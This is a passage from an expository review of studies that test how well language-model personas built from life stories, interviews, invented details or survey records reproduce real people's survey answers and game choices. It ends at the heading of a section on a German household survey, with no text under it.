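### Partisan giving in cooperation games

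*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects* extended the method from opinions to choices about money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another, who has no say. In the trust game, a sender passes on some money, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. In both games, Americans tend to give more to members of their own party.

The researchers made two additions to the stories. They stated the year of the original experiment, by having an interviewer ask what year it was and filling in the answer. They also used a consistency check to remove implausible responses. The table shows how much more the players gave to their own party than to the other, averaged over Democrats and Republicans. The model is Mistral Small:

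| Game and year | People | Story only | Story, year and consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

The averages are close, but only when the story is combined with both additions. Demographic prompts with the same additions were sometimes more accurate. For Republicans in the 2015 trust game, for example, the question-and-answer prompt gave a difference of 1.17 and the story gave 1.37, compared with 1.22 among people.

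The study then used the personas to investigate why the 2019 dictator game showed so much more partisanship than the 2014 one. The researchers who ran the later game had suggested that Americans had become more partisan. In the simulation, changing the year from 2014 to 2019 raised the partisan difference by 0.40, while switching to the later game's instructions raised it by 1.18. Those instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. The change in instructions is a plausible explanation, but no one tested people on the other combinations, such as the later instructions in 2014, so only a new experiment with people could confirm it.

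### A ready-made collection of stories

Generating and matching thousands of stories takes programming skill and computing power. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a free web platform that does this for the user and already holds 34,907 stories. The user writes a survey, chooses the groups to represent and selects a model. The platform stores estimated probabilities of attributes such as age and religion for each story. It can pick the stories that best fit a description or, for samples of up to 50, fill a quota for each group.

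Yu and colleagues repeated the three Pew surveys with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Their stories reduced the distance by 37%, 37% and 23% compared with the better demographic prompt on each survey. These gains are much larger than Anthology's, although the model is smaller. Their stories are also longer and more consistent than those in Anthology, but the two papers differ in too many ways to tell which change produced the larger gains.

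In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the funnier of two captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon. Most of its 20 choices matched people's preference in 29 of 49 contests when the prompts contained life stories, and in 25 when they contained short demographic descriptions. This difference could easily be chance. The increase in the share of individual choices that matched people's preference was more convincing, from 52.0% with descriptions to 59.8% with stories.

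The platform's creators recommend it for trying out a questionnaire before paying human participants. The stories are all in English, and the narrators know nothing about events after their stories were written.

### Interviews with real people

All the narrators so far are invented, even when their stories are paired with real respondents' demographics. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with real people instead. A voice-operated AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script from the American Voices Project and improvising follow-up questions. Participants' answers averaged 6,491 words per person.

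The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five psychology experiments. Repeating everything except the interview two weeks later showed how consistent their own answers were.

The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and its best-known result is that the interview-based agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own two weeks later, so the score is not a simple rate of agreement. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that scores 85% matches 68% of their answers. Demographic agents scored about 70% on the same measure. Researchers disagree about how to score interview-based agents, but recent papers such as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour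 of European Populations* (2026) still cite the 85%.

The current version of the paper replaces the original GPT-4o results with ones from Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the plain agreement rates. They cover 150 questions, after the researchers had removed 27 that overlapped with the interview:

| Content of the persona | Same answer as the person | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
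| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| No persona: the most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The ratios look impressive partly because the baseline is high. Predicting the most common answer for every participant already scores 75%, and demographics add almost nothing to that. The interview adds ten percentage points of actual agreement, about half the gap between the common-answer score and the participants' own consistency.

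A short self-description did no better than demographics, so it is not enough for the text to be first-person and true; it also has to contain information relevant to the questions. Answers to other survey questions worked as well as the interview, even though they have no plot or voice. Interviews did better on background, work and religion, and survey answers did better on attitudes, which explains why combining them helped.

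Park and colleagues also tested which parts of the transcripts the model used. Reducing each interview to a bullet-pointed summary, which removed the person's way of speaking, lowered agreement only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered it to 67.1%. The facts in a story therefore seem to matter far more than its voice, at least for a recent instruction-tuned model answering multiple-choice questions. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

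The interviews didn't help predict individual choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. With every type of persona, the model's choices were closer to the ones that earn the most money than people's choices were. The errors in predicting individuals don't contradict the results on partisan giving, which concerned the average difference between parties rather than how much each person gave.

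Adding the interview and survey answers made the personas' responses less uniform. The responses had 87% of the human standard deviation, compared with 70% for demographic personas. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

Other studies have looked for cheaper records. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses more than 11,000 hours of archived interviews with 1,000 public figures. This avoids recruiting participants, but the model's training text may already include information about these people, so good results might not carry over to people who aren't public figures. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives each persona about 175 of a real person's survey answers and asks it about retirement. Personas with only seven demographic attributes gave answers that clustered around the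 average. Using the survey answers reduced this clustering but didn't eliminate it.

### Stories against the alternatives

Anthology and its successors mostly compare stories with plain demographic prompts. Ye and colleagues' *MetaPersona*, which searches published research for characteristics that predict an outcome, also compares stories with prompts based on those characteristics. A model wrote the stories in *MetaPersona* from the respondent's demographics alone, so every other detail was invented.

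Whether such a story helped depended largely on the model. The three tasks covered judgments of headlines, attitudes to income redistribution, and software developers' views of AI tools. Compared with demographics alone, the story lowered the average error on all three tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and on none with GPT-5.2. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the error on AI tools, left it almost unchanged on redistribution, and raised it on headlines.

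On the question about AI tools, personas given relevant characteristics matched respondents better than personas given vivid life stories. Ye and colleagues measured agreement with a score that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Across the three models, demographics scored 0.05 to 0.09, stories 0.04 to 0.09, and the selected characteristics 0.31 to 0.40. The software had to infer these characteristics too, but it relied on relationships from published studies, whereas the story writer could add anything plausible. Ye and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

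Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare invented stories with recorded events in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*. Essentialism is the belief that members of a social category share a fixed inner nature. To look for a similar pattern in personas, the researchers divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three groups by socioeconomic status. The respondents' own answers overlapped almost completely between groups, while those of demographic personas played by Llama 3.1 8B formed tighter, more separate clusters.

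LifeMem gives each persona a history that grows over time. The histories come from 100 people in a British household survey, with their answers from 15 rounds turned into short statements about events in their lives. For each question, LifeMem puts the five most relevant events into the prompt, with a preference for recent ones. It also goes beyond prompting by training a small set of extra weights for each person on that person's history.

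The table shows how far the distribution of answers was from the human one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match):

| Content of the persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 7.15 | 6.83 | 5.32 |
| Model-written backstory | 6.29 | 4.83 | 4.49 |
| Random events | 5.57 | 4.73 | 3.78 |
| Full recorded history | 4.93 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
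| LifeMem | 3.45 | 1.97 | 2.69 |

The invented backstory did better than the profile with every model, but worse than random events, which the researchers included to check whether a person's own history mattered. With Qwen, the random events did as well as the full history, so much of the improvement from a longer prompt may come from making the personas different from one another, whether or not the differences are true. With the other two models, the full history did clearly better than random events, and LifeMem did better still. Without its extra weights, LifeMem did slightly worse than the full history with both models.

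LifeMem also reduced the essentialist pattern. The personas' answers within each group still varied less than people's, but the shortfall was 25% to 37% smaller than with demographic profiles. The study compared whole distributions of answers, so it doesn't show whether each persona resembled the person it represented.

On this evidence, a long story is worth including when it records a real life and the questions cover many subjects, as in the General Social Survey. An invented story can improve a group's distribution of answers, especially with base models and on questions about how groups see each other. It is poorly suited to predicting individuals because it adds no facts about them. When all the questions concern one subject, a few measured answers on that subject are likely to be more useful than either kind of story.

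### Length, privacy and stories that belong to nobody

A long prompt adds expense and delay because the model has to process the story again for each call, unless the software can store and reuse the result. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviewer and participant together spoke almost 12,000 words per interview. Asking 1,052 such personas 150 questions each, with four questions per call, takes about 40,000 calls and sends the model nearly half a billion words of transcript. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama took 318 milliseconds per question with a full life history and 71 with a demographic profile. Summaries and shortened transcripts lost so little accuracy that they are an obvious way to save money and time.

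Collecting interviews is expensive too. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the first round and $30 for the second. They suggest that the expense is worthwhile mainly when researchers will reuse the personas for many purposes.

Interviews are useful because of details such as the speaker's town, job and divorce, but these also make the speaker recognizable, and replacing names does little to hide them. Park and colleagues told participants that they could not guarantee anonymity and that future models might infer more from the transcripts than current ones. Participants have 25 years to withdraw their data. The researchers have not released the interviews or the agents built from them, which protects participants but makes it harder for others to check the results.

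Chen and Kumar (2026), in *Synonymix*, try to keep the richness of life stories while hiding whom they came from. Their software breaks each story into events, people and themes, merges the parts that several stories share, and builds new personas from the combined material. In a test with 30 stories, the story that contributed most to a new persona supplied 13% of it on average. But the original stories were model-written, so the test does not show that the method protects real people or preserves what is distinctive about them.

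Invented life stories avoid the privacy problem because they describe no real person, but that also means nobody can correct them. Model-written descriptions also have their own biases. When stories are matched to respondents, one narrator can stand in for several people who have little in common beyond their demographics. Combining parts of different plausible stories can also produce an implausible life. Chen and Kumar warn that their method could produce a chronically ill 90-year-old who enjoys tennis.

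## Letting a language model invent the missing details

Few designers have a survey record or an interview for every person they want to simulate. More often, they take a few attributes from official statistics and ask a language model to invent the other details. These personas start from real figures, unlike the backstories that base models write from nothing.

Census tables rarely show how attributes combine, and combining them at random produces unlikely people, such as the widowed twenty-year-olds in the earlier example. Individual census records avoid this problem for the attributes they contain. *PERSONA* (2024), a test collection for studying how well models serve people with different values, therefore used such records from the American Community Survey. Its profiles also had to include psychological characteristics, which the records lack, so GPT-4 wrote the final versions.

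A completed profile can mix recorded and invented details in a single sentence. In one model-written backstory from Ye and colleagues, the narrator says, "I earned my bachelor's because I believe education opens doors." The survey had recorded the degree, but the model made up the reason.

### Four tiers of invented detail

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as the invented share grows. They sorted personas into four tiers:

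| Tier | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Sampled from census data, with no language model |
| Objective tabular | Adds income, education, occupation, marital status and similar facts | A model picks mostly from fixed categories |
| Subjective tabular | Adds Big Five scores, religion, ideology, party, lifestyle and quirks | A model picks a category or writes a short answer |
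| Descriptive | A free description of the person | A model writes it from the meta persona |

One study sampled 1,000 meta personas per US state and had six open models fill in the missing details, producing about a million personas. The models were Athene 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Nemotron 70B and a Qwen 2.5 model, all of which now have successors. The personas then voted in simulated presidential elections and answered more than 500 opinion questions.

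When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them in a simulation of the 2024 election, the meta personas came closest to the real result. Each further tier of personas shifted the vote towards the Democrats, and with descriptive personas the Democrats won every state. Donald Trump actually won 31 states. The simulated 2016 and 2020 elections shifted in the same direction, although the models' training data very probably included those results.

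The drift also appeared outside politics. Personas with more invented detail were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could not measure how far the personas' tastes were from those of real people. They did have human answers to 500 questions from Pew surveys, and on these the effect of the persona type varied by topic.

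One possible cause is that the descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the model invented a larger share of the details, as measured by software that rates the emotional tone of text. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the descriptive personas, which rarely mentioned hardship or bad experiences. The prompts asked for realistic and diverse people, but the model wrote each persona without access to the others, so it could not correct for having already written too many cheerful ones.

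The direction of the drift depends on the model. Li and colleagues found one exception, Yi-34B Chat, whose simulated results for the 2020 election leaned clearly to the right.

### Why a better answering model is not enough

Persona simulation has two steps that can go wrong separately: writing the persona and answering as that persona. If c stands for the sampled attributes, d for the invented details and a for an answer, the share of personas giving that answer is

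P(a) = Σ P(c) × P(d | c) × P(a | c, d)

where the sum runs over all combinations of c and d. Census data can make P(c) correct. A perfect answering model would make P(a | c, d) correct. But P(d | c), the probability of each detail given the attributes, comes from the model that wrote the personas.

For example, suppose half the people in a demographic group are liberal and half are conservative, and 90% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives vote Democratic. The group's Democratic share is then 50%. If the model that writes the personas makes 80% of them liberal, the share becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, even though the liberal and conservative personas vote at the same rates as real liberals and conservatives. Reweighting by age, sex, race and state can't correct this, because the personas already match the population on those attributes.

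Li and colleagues also had each model answer as the personas that the other models had written, and the bias persisted. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, repeated part of the test with a newer answering model. They had GPT-4.1 vote in the 2024 election as personas from nine states, using both meta personas and objective tabular personas whose missing details Llama 3.1 70B had filled in. GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in eight states with the meta personas but in only five with the objective ones. In every state, it voted Democratic more often as the objective personas, although their invented details covered attributes such as income and education and did not mention politics.

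This comparison holds the answering model constant, so the added details must have caused the change. Those details may have been wrong, or GPT-4.1 may have read too much into them, such as a college degree, even if the right number of personas had one. Li and Yao leave both explanations open. Comparing the invented education and income details with official totals would help distinguish them.

The meta personas were not very accurate either. When GPT-4.1 answered as the Californian personas, 98.2% voted Democratic, compared with 58.7% of the state's real voters. The simulation picked the right winner, but that is easy in a safe state. A model's answers can still be very inaccurate when its personas contain almost no invented detail.

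### Inventing a person from personality traits

A personality persona leaves even more to invent. In *The Personality Trap*, five models each completed personas from the same 826 sets of answers to a 24-question yes-or-no personality test. These are the average shares of personas with certain attributes:

| Model | Women | White | Progressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 35% | 0% |
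| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 16% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 37% | 43% |

All the models received the same input, so the differences between rows come from the models. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 would have changed the population from mostly male and nonbinary to almost entirely female. None of the models wrote a Muslim or Jewish persona. The typical persona was about 30, lived in a large American city and worked in a field that requires a degree.

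GPT-4o generated the test answers for an earlier study modelled on a group of young people, 79% of them female, with an average age of about 19. The personas therefore have no real respondents behind them, but the results are clearly far from both that group and the general population. All five models are old, and newer ones may have different defaults.

The researchers also changed the answers to give every persona the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that the test's creators associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of nonbinary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of men rose from 78% to 94%. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to nonbinary identity in people, and warn that the association could portray nonbinary people as disordered.

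Most of these personas reproduced the intended personality well when they retook the test. For instance, Claude's high-psychoticism personas averaged 5.51 out of 6. A designer who checked only the traits would have approved the personas without noticing the details the model had added.

### A million people from one model

Designers can also download finished personas. PersonaHub contains over a billion short descriptions derived from web text. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron-Personas collections start from official statistics for each country. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how NVIDIA built the American collection. A statistical model reproduces selected combinations of census attributes, and the software adds Big Five descriptions. A language model then writes an intermediate profile in one call and personas for particular contexts in a second.

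The Korean collection has a million records, with narratives written by Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that the creators treated some of the sampled attributes as unrelated because they lacked data on the combinations. An earlier audit of those combinations found that the collection could match official figures for each of two attributes without matching the figures for the two together.

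In *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, Song and Hong (2026) searched the narratives of all million records for terms related to watching videos, using social media, gaming, reading webtoons or e-books, and listening to music or podcasts. At least one activity other than watching videos appeared in the narratives of 49.4% of personas under 30, compared with only 2.3% of those aged 70 and over.

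Older Koreans may well do less of these things, and a life story can leave out a person's habits, so Song and Hong caution against reading the figures as errors in measured behaviour. But a company that drew its older test customers from this collection would find hardly any who play games or listen to podcasts, however many personas it used. Some regional differences seem less likely to reflect real habits. An estimated 5.2% of narratives in Busan centred on listening, compared with 0.6% in Seoul, and Song and Hong do not trace the cause.

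Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had about 8,000 of these personas answer questions from a national media survey. When Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model K-EXAONE answered as the personas, the share using each of eight services differed from the survey by an average of 14 to 19 percentage points. Gemini's errors followed an age stereotype, with too few older personas using video streaming. K-EXAONE's errors looked more like a general tendency to say yes. Both models read the same descriptions, so the narratives alone can't explain why their errors differed so much.

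### The case for more detail

Bai and colleagues found that profiles enriched by a model can bring average personality scores closer to human ones. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took enrichment much further, giving each persona about 200 attributes. They agree with Li and colleagues that models without guidance produce stereotyped and overly cheerful people, but they attribute this to how the model chooses details.

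The method starts with a tree of 8,496 human attributes extracted from conversations with chatbots. To write a persona, the software draws age, gender, occupation and location from prepared tables. A language model then infers the person's values, invents one to three life events and derives interests from them. The software picks further attributes from the tree, and the model fills them in one at a time, taking into account the profile so far. Half of these attributes are closely related to the core of the profile, 30% moderately and 20% distantly, so that the person has some unexpected traits.

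The test used six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, with 100 simulated responses per country and method. Wang and colleagues report a gap to human answers 31.7% smaller than before. That figure matches the drop in average Wasserstein distance from 1.06 with "cultural prompting" to 0.72 with their method. Cultural prompting asks the model to answer as an average person from the country. Because it describes the same person every time, the answers should vary little, and almost any varied set of personas would have an advantage.

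OpenCharacter, which also generates detailed personas, is a stronger baseline. Its average distance was 0.83, so DeepPersona's was about 13% smaller, but OpenCharacter did slightly better in Australia. The experiment included no personas with only the four attributes from the tables, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the invented details and how much from sampling a varied population.

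Wang and colleagues repeated the German test with DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found similar gains. In a separate test of personalized advice, though, ratings peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and fell at 300.

### When detail makes little difference

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated choices with those of 2,073 participants in 29 studies. Organizations had asked the participants to choose between designs, such as two versions of a web page, in 78 tasks. In the main condition, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience, with its mix of ages, education, personalities and experience, and generated answers in batches of 20. The simulated choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks, compared with 46% for a generic audience with no specified features, a gap of about two tasks.

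Describing participants one at a time raised the share of tasks with significant differences to 91%, because the answers became nearly uniform. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 in the main condition lowered that share from 44% to 38%, which could be due to chance.

This study shows that even well-founded detail may not help when it has little bearing on the question. Someone's age and extraversion, for example, reveal very little about which of two layouts they will find clearer. The study is sometimes the wrong evidence against invented biographies, because almost all of its detail came from recruitment criteria, questionnaires and population statistics rather than invention.

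*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* does test invented detail. Its 30 tests come from 15 published studies of people, and a score of 100 means that the simulation matched the published result. The researchers compared four lines of demographics with three kinds of model-written addition. These are the averages for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the standard prompt:

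| Content of the persona | Attitudes (4 tests) | Behaviour (11 tests) | Relationships between measures (15 tests) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 57.8 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 58.1 |
| With a general biography | 65.8 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| With general views on security and privacy | 69.7 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| With details written for the test | 50.3 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |

The overall scores are almost equal, and they were even closer across all twelve models in the study. However, a general biography raised the attitude score by 8 points, meaning that average answers moved about 0.16 standard deviations closer to people's. It did not improve the behaviour score, and there are so few attitude tests that the gain barely changes the total.

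Details written for the test improved the simulation of behaviour but made the simulation of attitudes worse. One attitude question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the invented details covered this kind of precaution, 754 of 759 personas gave the highest answer. When the details included only general views on security and privacy, 461 did, and some of the others explained that they had no shredder. The closer an invented detail is to the question, the more the answer depends on the assumptions of the model that wrote the detail.

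### How much the source of a detail explains

A detail that a language model invents adds no facts about a particular person. Two people with the same attributes are equally likely to be given it, whatever they actually think, so it can't help tell them apart the way a recorded detail can.

Adding recorded details improved accuracy in Li and Yao's second experiment, whereas invented details had made the results worse in their election test. They gave GPT-4.1 recorded facts about 100 participants in a Pew survey, then added 30 more facts about their health habits and beliefs. Accuracy rose from 59% to 75% on whether modern medical treatments are worth the cost, a question that divided people almost evenly, and from 82% to 88% on the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines. The recorded additions were also closely related to the questions, so the two experiments differ in more than the source of the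 detail.

Where the details come from matters less when the goal is to match a group's overall distribution, since invented details can help by making personas differ from one another, as the LifeMem results suggested. This probably explains part of DeepPersona's gain. The same details can also shift the average toward the writing model's biases, as in Li and colleagues' simulated elections. Whether the set of personas improves depends on which effect is larger for the question being asked.

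The distinction therefore explains only part of the disagreement. It doesn't explain why recorded details didn't help with design preferences, or why digital twins built from extensive records gain little from them. It seems to matter at least as much whether the details are relevant to the question and whether the researcher measures individuals or groups.

To complete a persona, a designer can take any detail likely to affect the answers from survey records and let the model write only the connecting text. For an election study, party and ideology should come from a survey that also recorded age, race and education, so that the combinations are real. Even additions that seem harmless need checking, because hobbies and jobs can suggest political views. Storing each detail with its source lets later users remove the invented details and see whether the result changes.

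## Comparing personas with the people and polls they stand for

A digital twin should have the best chance of matching a real person, because its prompt contains only recorded details about that person. Researchers can ask the person and the twin the same new questions and compare their answers one by one.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran an unusually broad test of this kind. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The earlier questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic choices and classic experiments on biased judgment, and took each person nearly two and a half hours to answer. The prompt for each person's twin contained all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

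The new studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered these outcomes, putting them on public record before collecting the data. Each twin received the same survey as its person, including the same version of any part that varied at random. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

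These are the average results for GPT-4.1, the main model:

| Content of the persona | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full persona, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the model's gain in accuracy over random answers came without any information about the person. The empty persona scored 0.105 higher than random answers, and the full persona scored 0.119 higher. The difference between the full persona and the demographic one could easily be due to chance.

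The extra answers did more to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. (The empty persona's correlation is above zero because different versions of a question drew different answers from both people and the model.)

On a few outcomes the gain was much larger. For people's ratings of how much they lacked control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full persona, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full personas were much better at predicting who would give higher or lower ratings than others, but the predicted ratings were only slightly closer to the actual ones.

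The twins were not very accurate as a group either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from surveying only ten randomly chosen people.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier answers, and Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero still had the highest correlation, 0.232. A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full record. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

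Correlations also varied by topic. They tended to be higher for questions about reasoning, technology and social behaviour, and were lower for political questions and those where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

### How much the recorded answers could predict

The language model only partly explains the weak correlations. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same recorded answers. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other people's answers to the new question. Even with data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Another method might predict better, but this result suggests that personality scales and reasoning tests contain limited information about whether somebody will share a particular article.

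The comparison is also the study's best evidence that the twins are useful. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins were given none of these answers.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins differed from people. They found these differences by exploring the data rather than testing predictions made in advance.

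The most clear-cut finding is that the twins were too like one another, which the paper calls insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a twin differed from its person by an average of 0.252, but from the empty persona by only 0.175.

The paper also reports stereotyping, because the full personas' answers were even closer to those of the demographic personas, with a gap of 0.132. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since both kinds of persona contained the same demographics and ran on the same model. Their answers would be similar even if the model made good use of the other information in the full personas. The finding that hundreds of additional answers left accuracy almost unchanged is stronger evidence.

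Peng and colleagues found a representation bias, with twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Part of the reason could be that training text contains more writing by educated people. Moderates may also be easier to match when the twins' answers cluster near the middle.

The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions, which the paper calls ideological bias. They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They also described targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used the twins to test a new data policy would probably underestimate the objections.

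Finally, the twins knew too much and were too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes.

These errors are hard to anticipate. The researchers asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The range of their predictions included the true effect among people in all five cases, but the effect among twins in only two.

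### Why earlier twins looked better

The recorded answers in the mega-study came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which had reported encouraging results. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds and published the data as Twin-2K-500. They built twins with GPT-4.1 mini, holding back 88 questions to test them on. The twins answered these with 71.72% accuracy. When people answered the same questions again some weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's own gives the paper's best-known figure, about 88%.

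There is a good reason for dividing. Nobody can expect a twin to predict an answer that the person would not repeat. But as with the 85% for Park and colleagues' interview agents, the resulting percentage has a high starting point. Random guessing had an accuracy of 59.17% in this test, which is already 72% of the human figure. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and people's own consistency scores 1, the twins score

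(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56

Even 0.56 probably overstates how much the personal information helps. The main comparison did not include an empty persona, and in the mega-study an empty persona accounted for most of the improvement over guessing.

Park and colleagues also calculated their correlations across questions, which is a much easier test than the mega-study's correlation across people.

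A third difference is that the earlier tests used familiar questions. Toubia and colleagues tested their twins mainly on famous experiments, such as the "Linda" problem, in which many people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The text that models learn from contains many descriptions of these experiments and their results. The mega-study provides some evidence that this familiarity matters, since the twins strongly tended to stick with the default option in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one.

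But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the twins reproduced only about half of the famous effects. Sometimes the model's knowledge prevented an effect. In one experiment, people see a high or a low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and their estimates shift towards that number. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, so the number could shift very few of the twins' estimates.

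The twins also differed from people in their attitudes. When offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. About 45% of people supported deporting more of those in the country illegally, compared with 26% of the twins.

### Which answers are easy to match

Averages over many questions can hide large differences between the questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. It built personas from people's answers before 2023 and compared the personas' answers with those the same people gave from 2023 on. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

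Each main test covered 500 people. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires, which cover subjects such as health, work, family and politics. The last column measures how far the personas' distribution of answers was from the human one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Content of the persona | Same answer as the person | Distance between distributions |
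|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, with related earlier answers quoted | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The fullest persona reduced the distance between distributions by 42% but matched only about five more answers per hundred. Some of the improvement in the last column comes from varying the prompt, since the researchers sent the model the same prompt 500 times when they used no persona. The choice of model mattered less than the persona's content, and the best result for any model was 53.6%, from Gemini.

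The personas came closest to the human distributions on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. Background facts or earlier answers often settle such questions. For example, a persona that states marital status and number of children leaves little to guess about the household. The personas did worst on leisure, personality and how connected people feel to others.

The strongest predictor of a match was how much people's answers to a question varied. The personas did better on questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, on questions with only two options, and for respondents who usually gave common answers. Jia and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether each of about 133,000 persona answers would match the person's. It was right 68.5% of the time when given only the form of the question and some facts about the respondent, so a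 researcher can get a rough idea of which questions are risky before running a survey. Accuracy rose to 75.7% when the model was also given how varied the human answers were.

Accuracy hardly differed by gender, age or stage of family life. Jia and colleagues did not compare groups by education, income or political views, which is where accuracy varied in the mega-study, so the two findings don't conflict. Their sample may also have been easier than usual, since they favoured respondents who had answered many questions.

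Market researchers often sort people into segments whose members answer alike, and the personas almost completely failed to reproduce these segments. Jia and colleagues segmented people and personas separately, then compared the two sets of groups. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no combination of model and persona scored above 0.133, and most scored 0.

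### Better results from a German household survey

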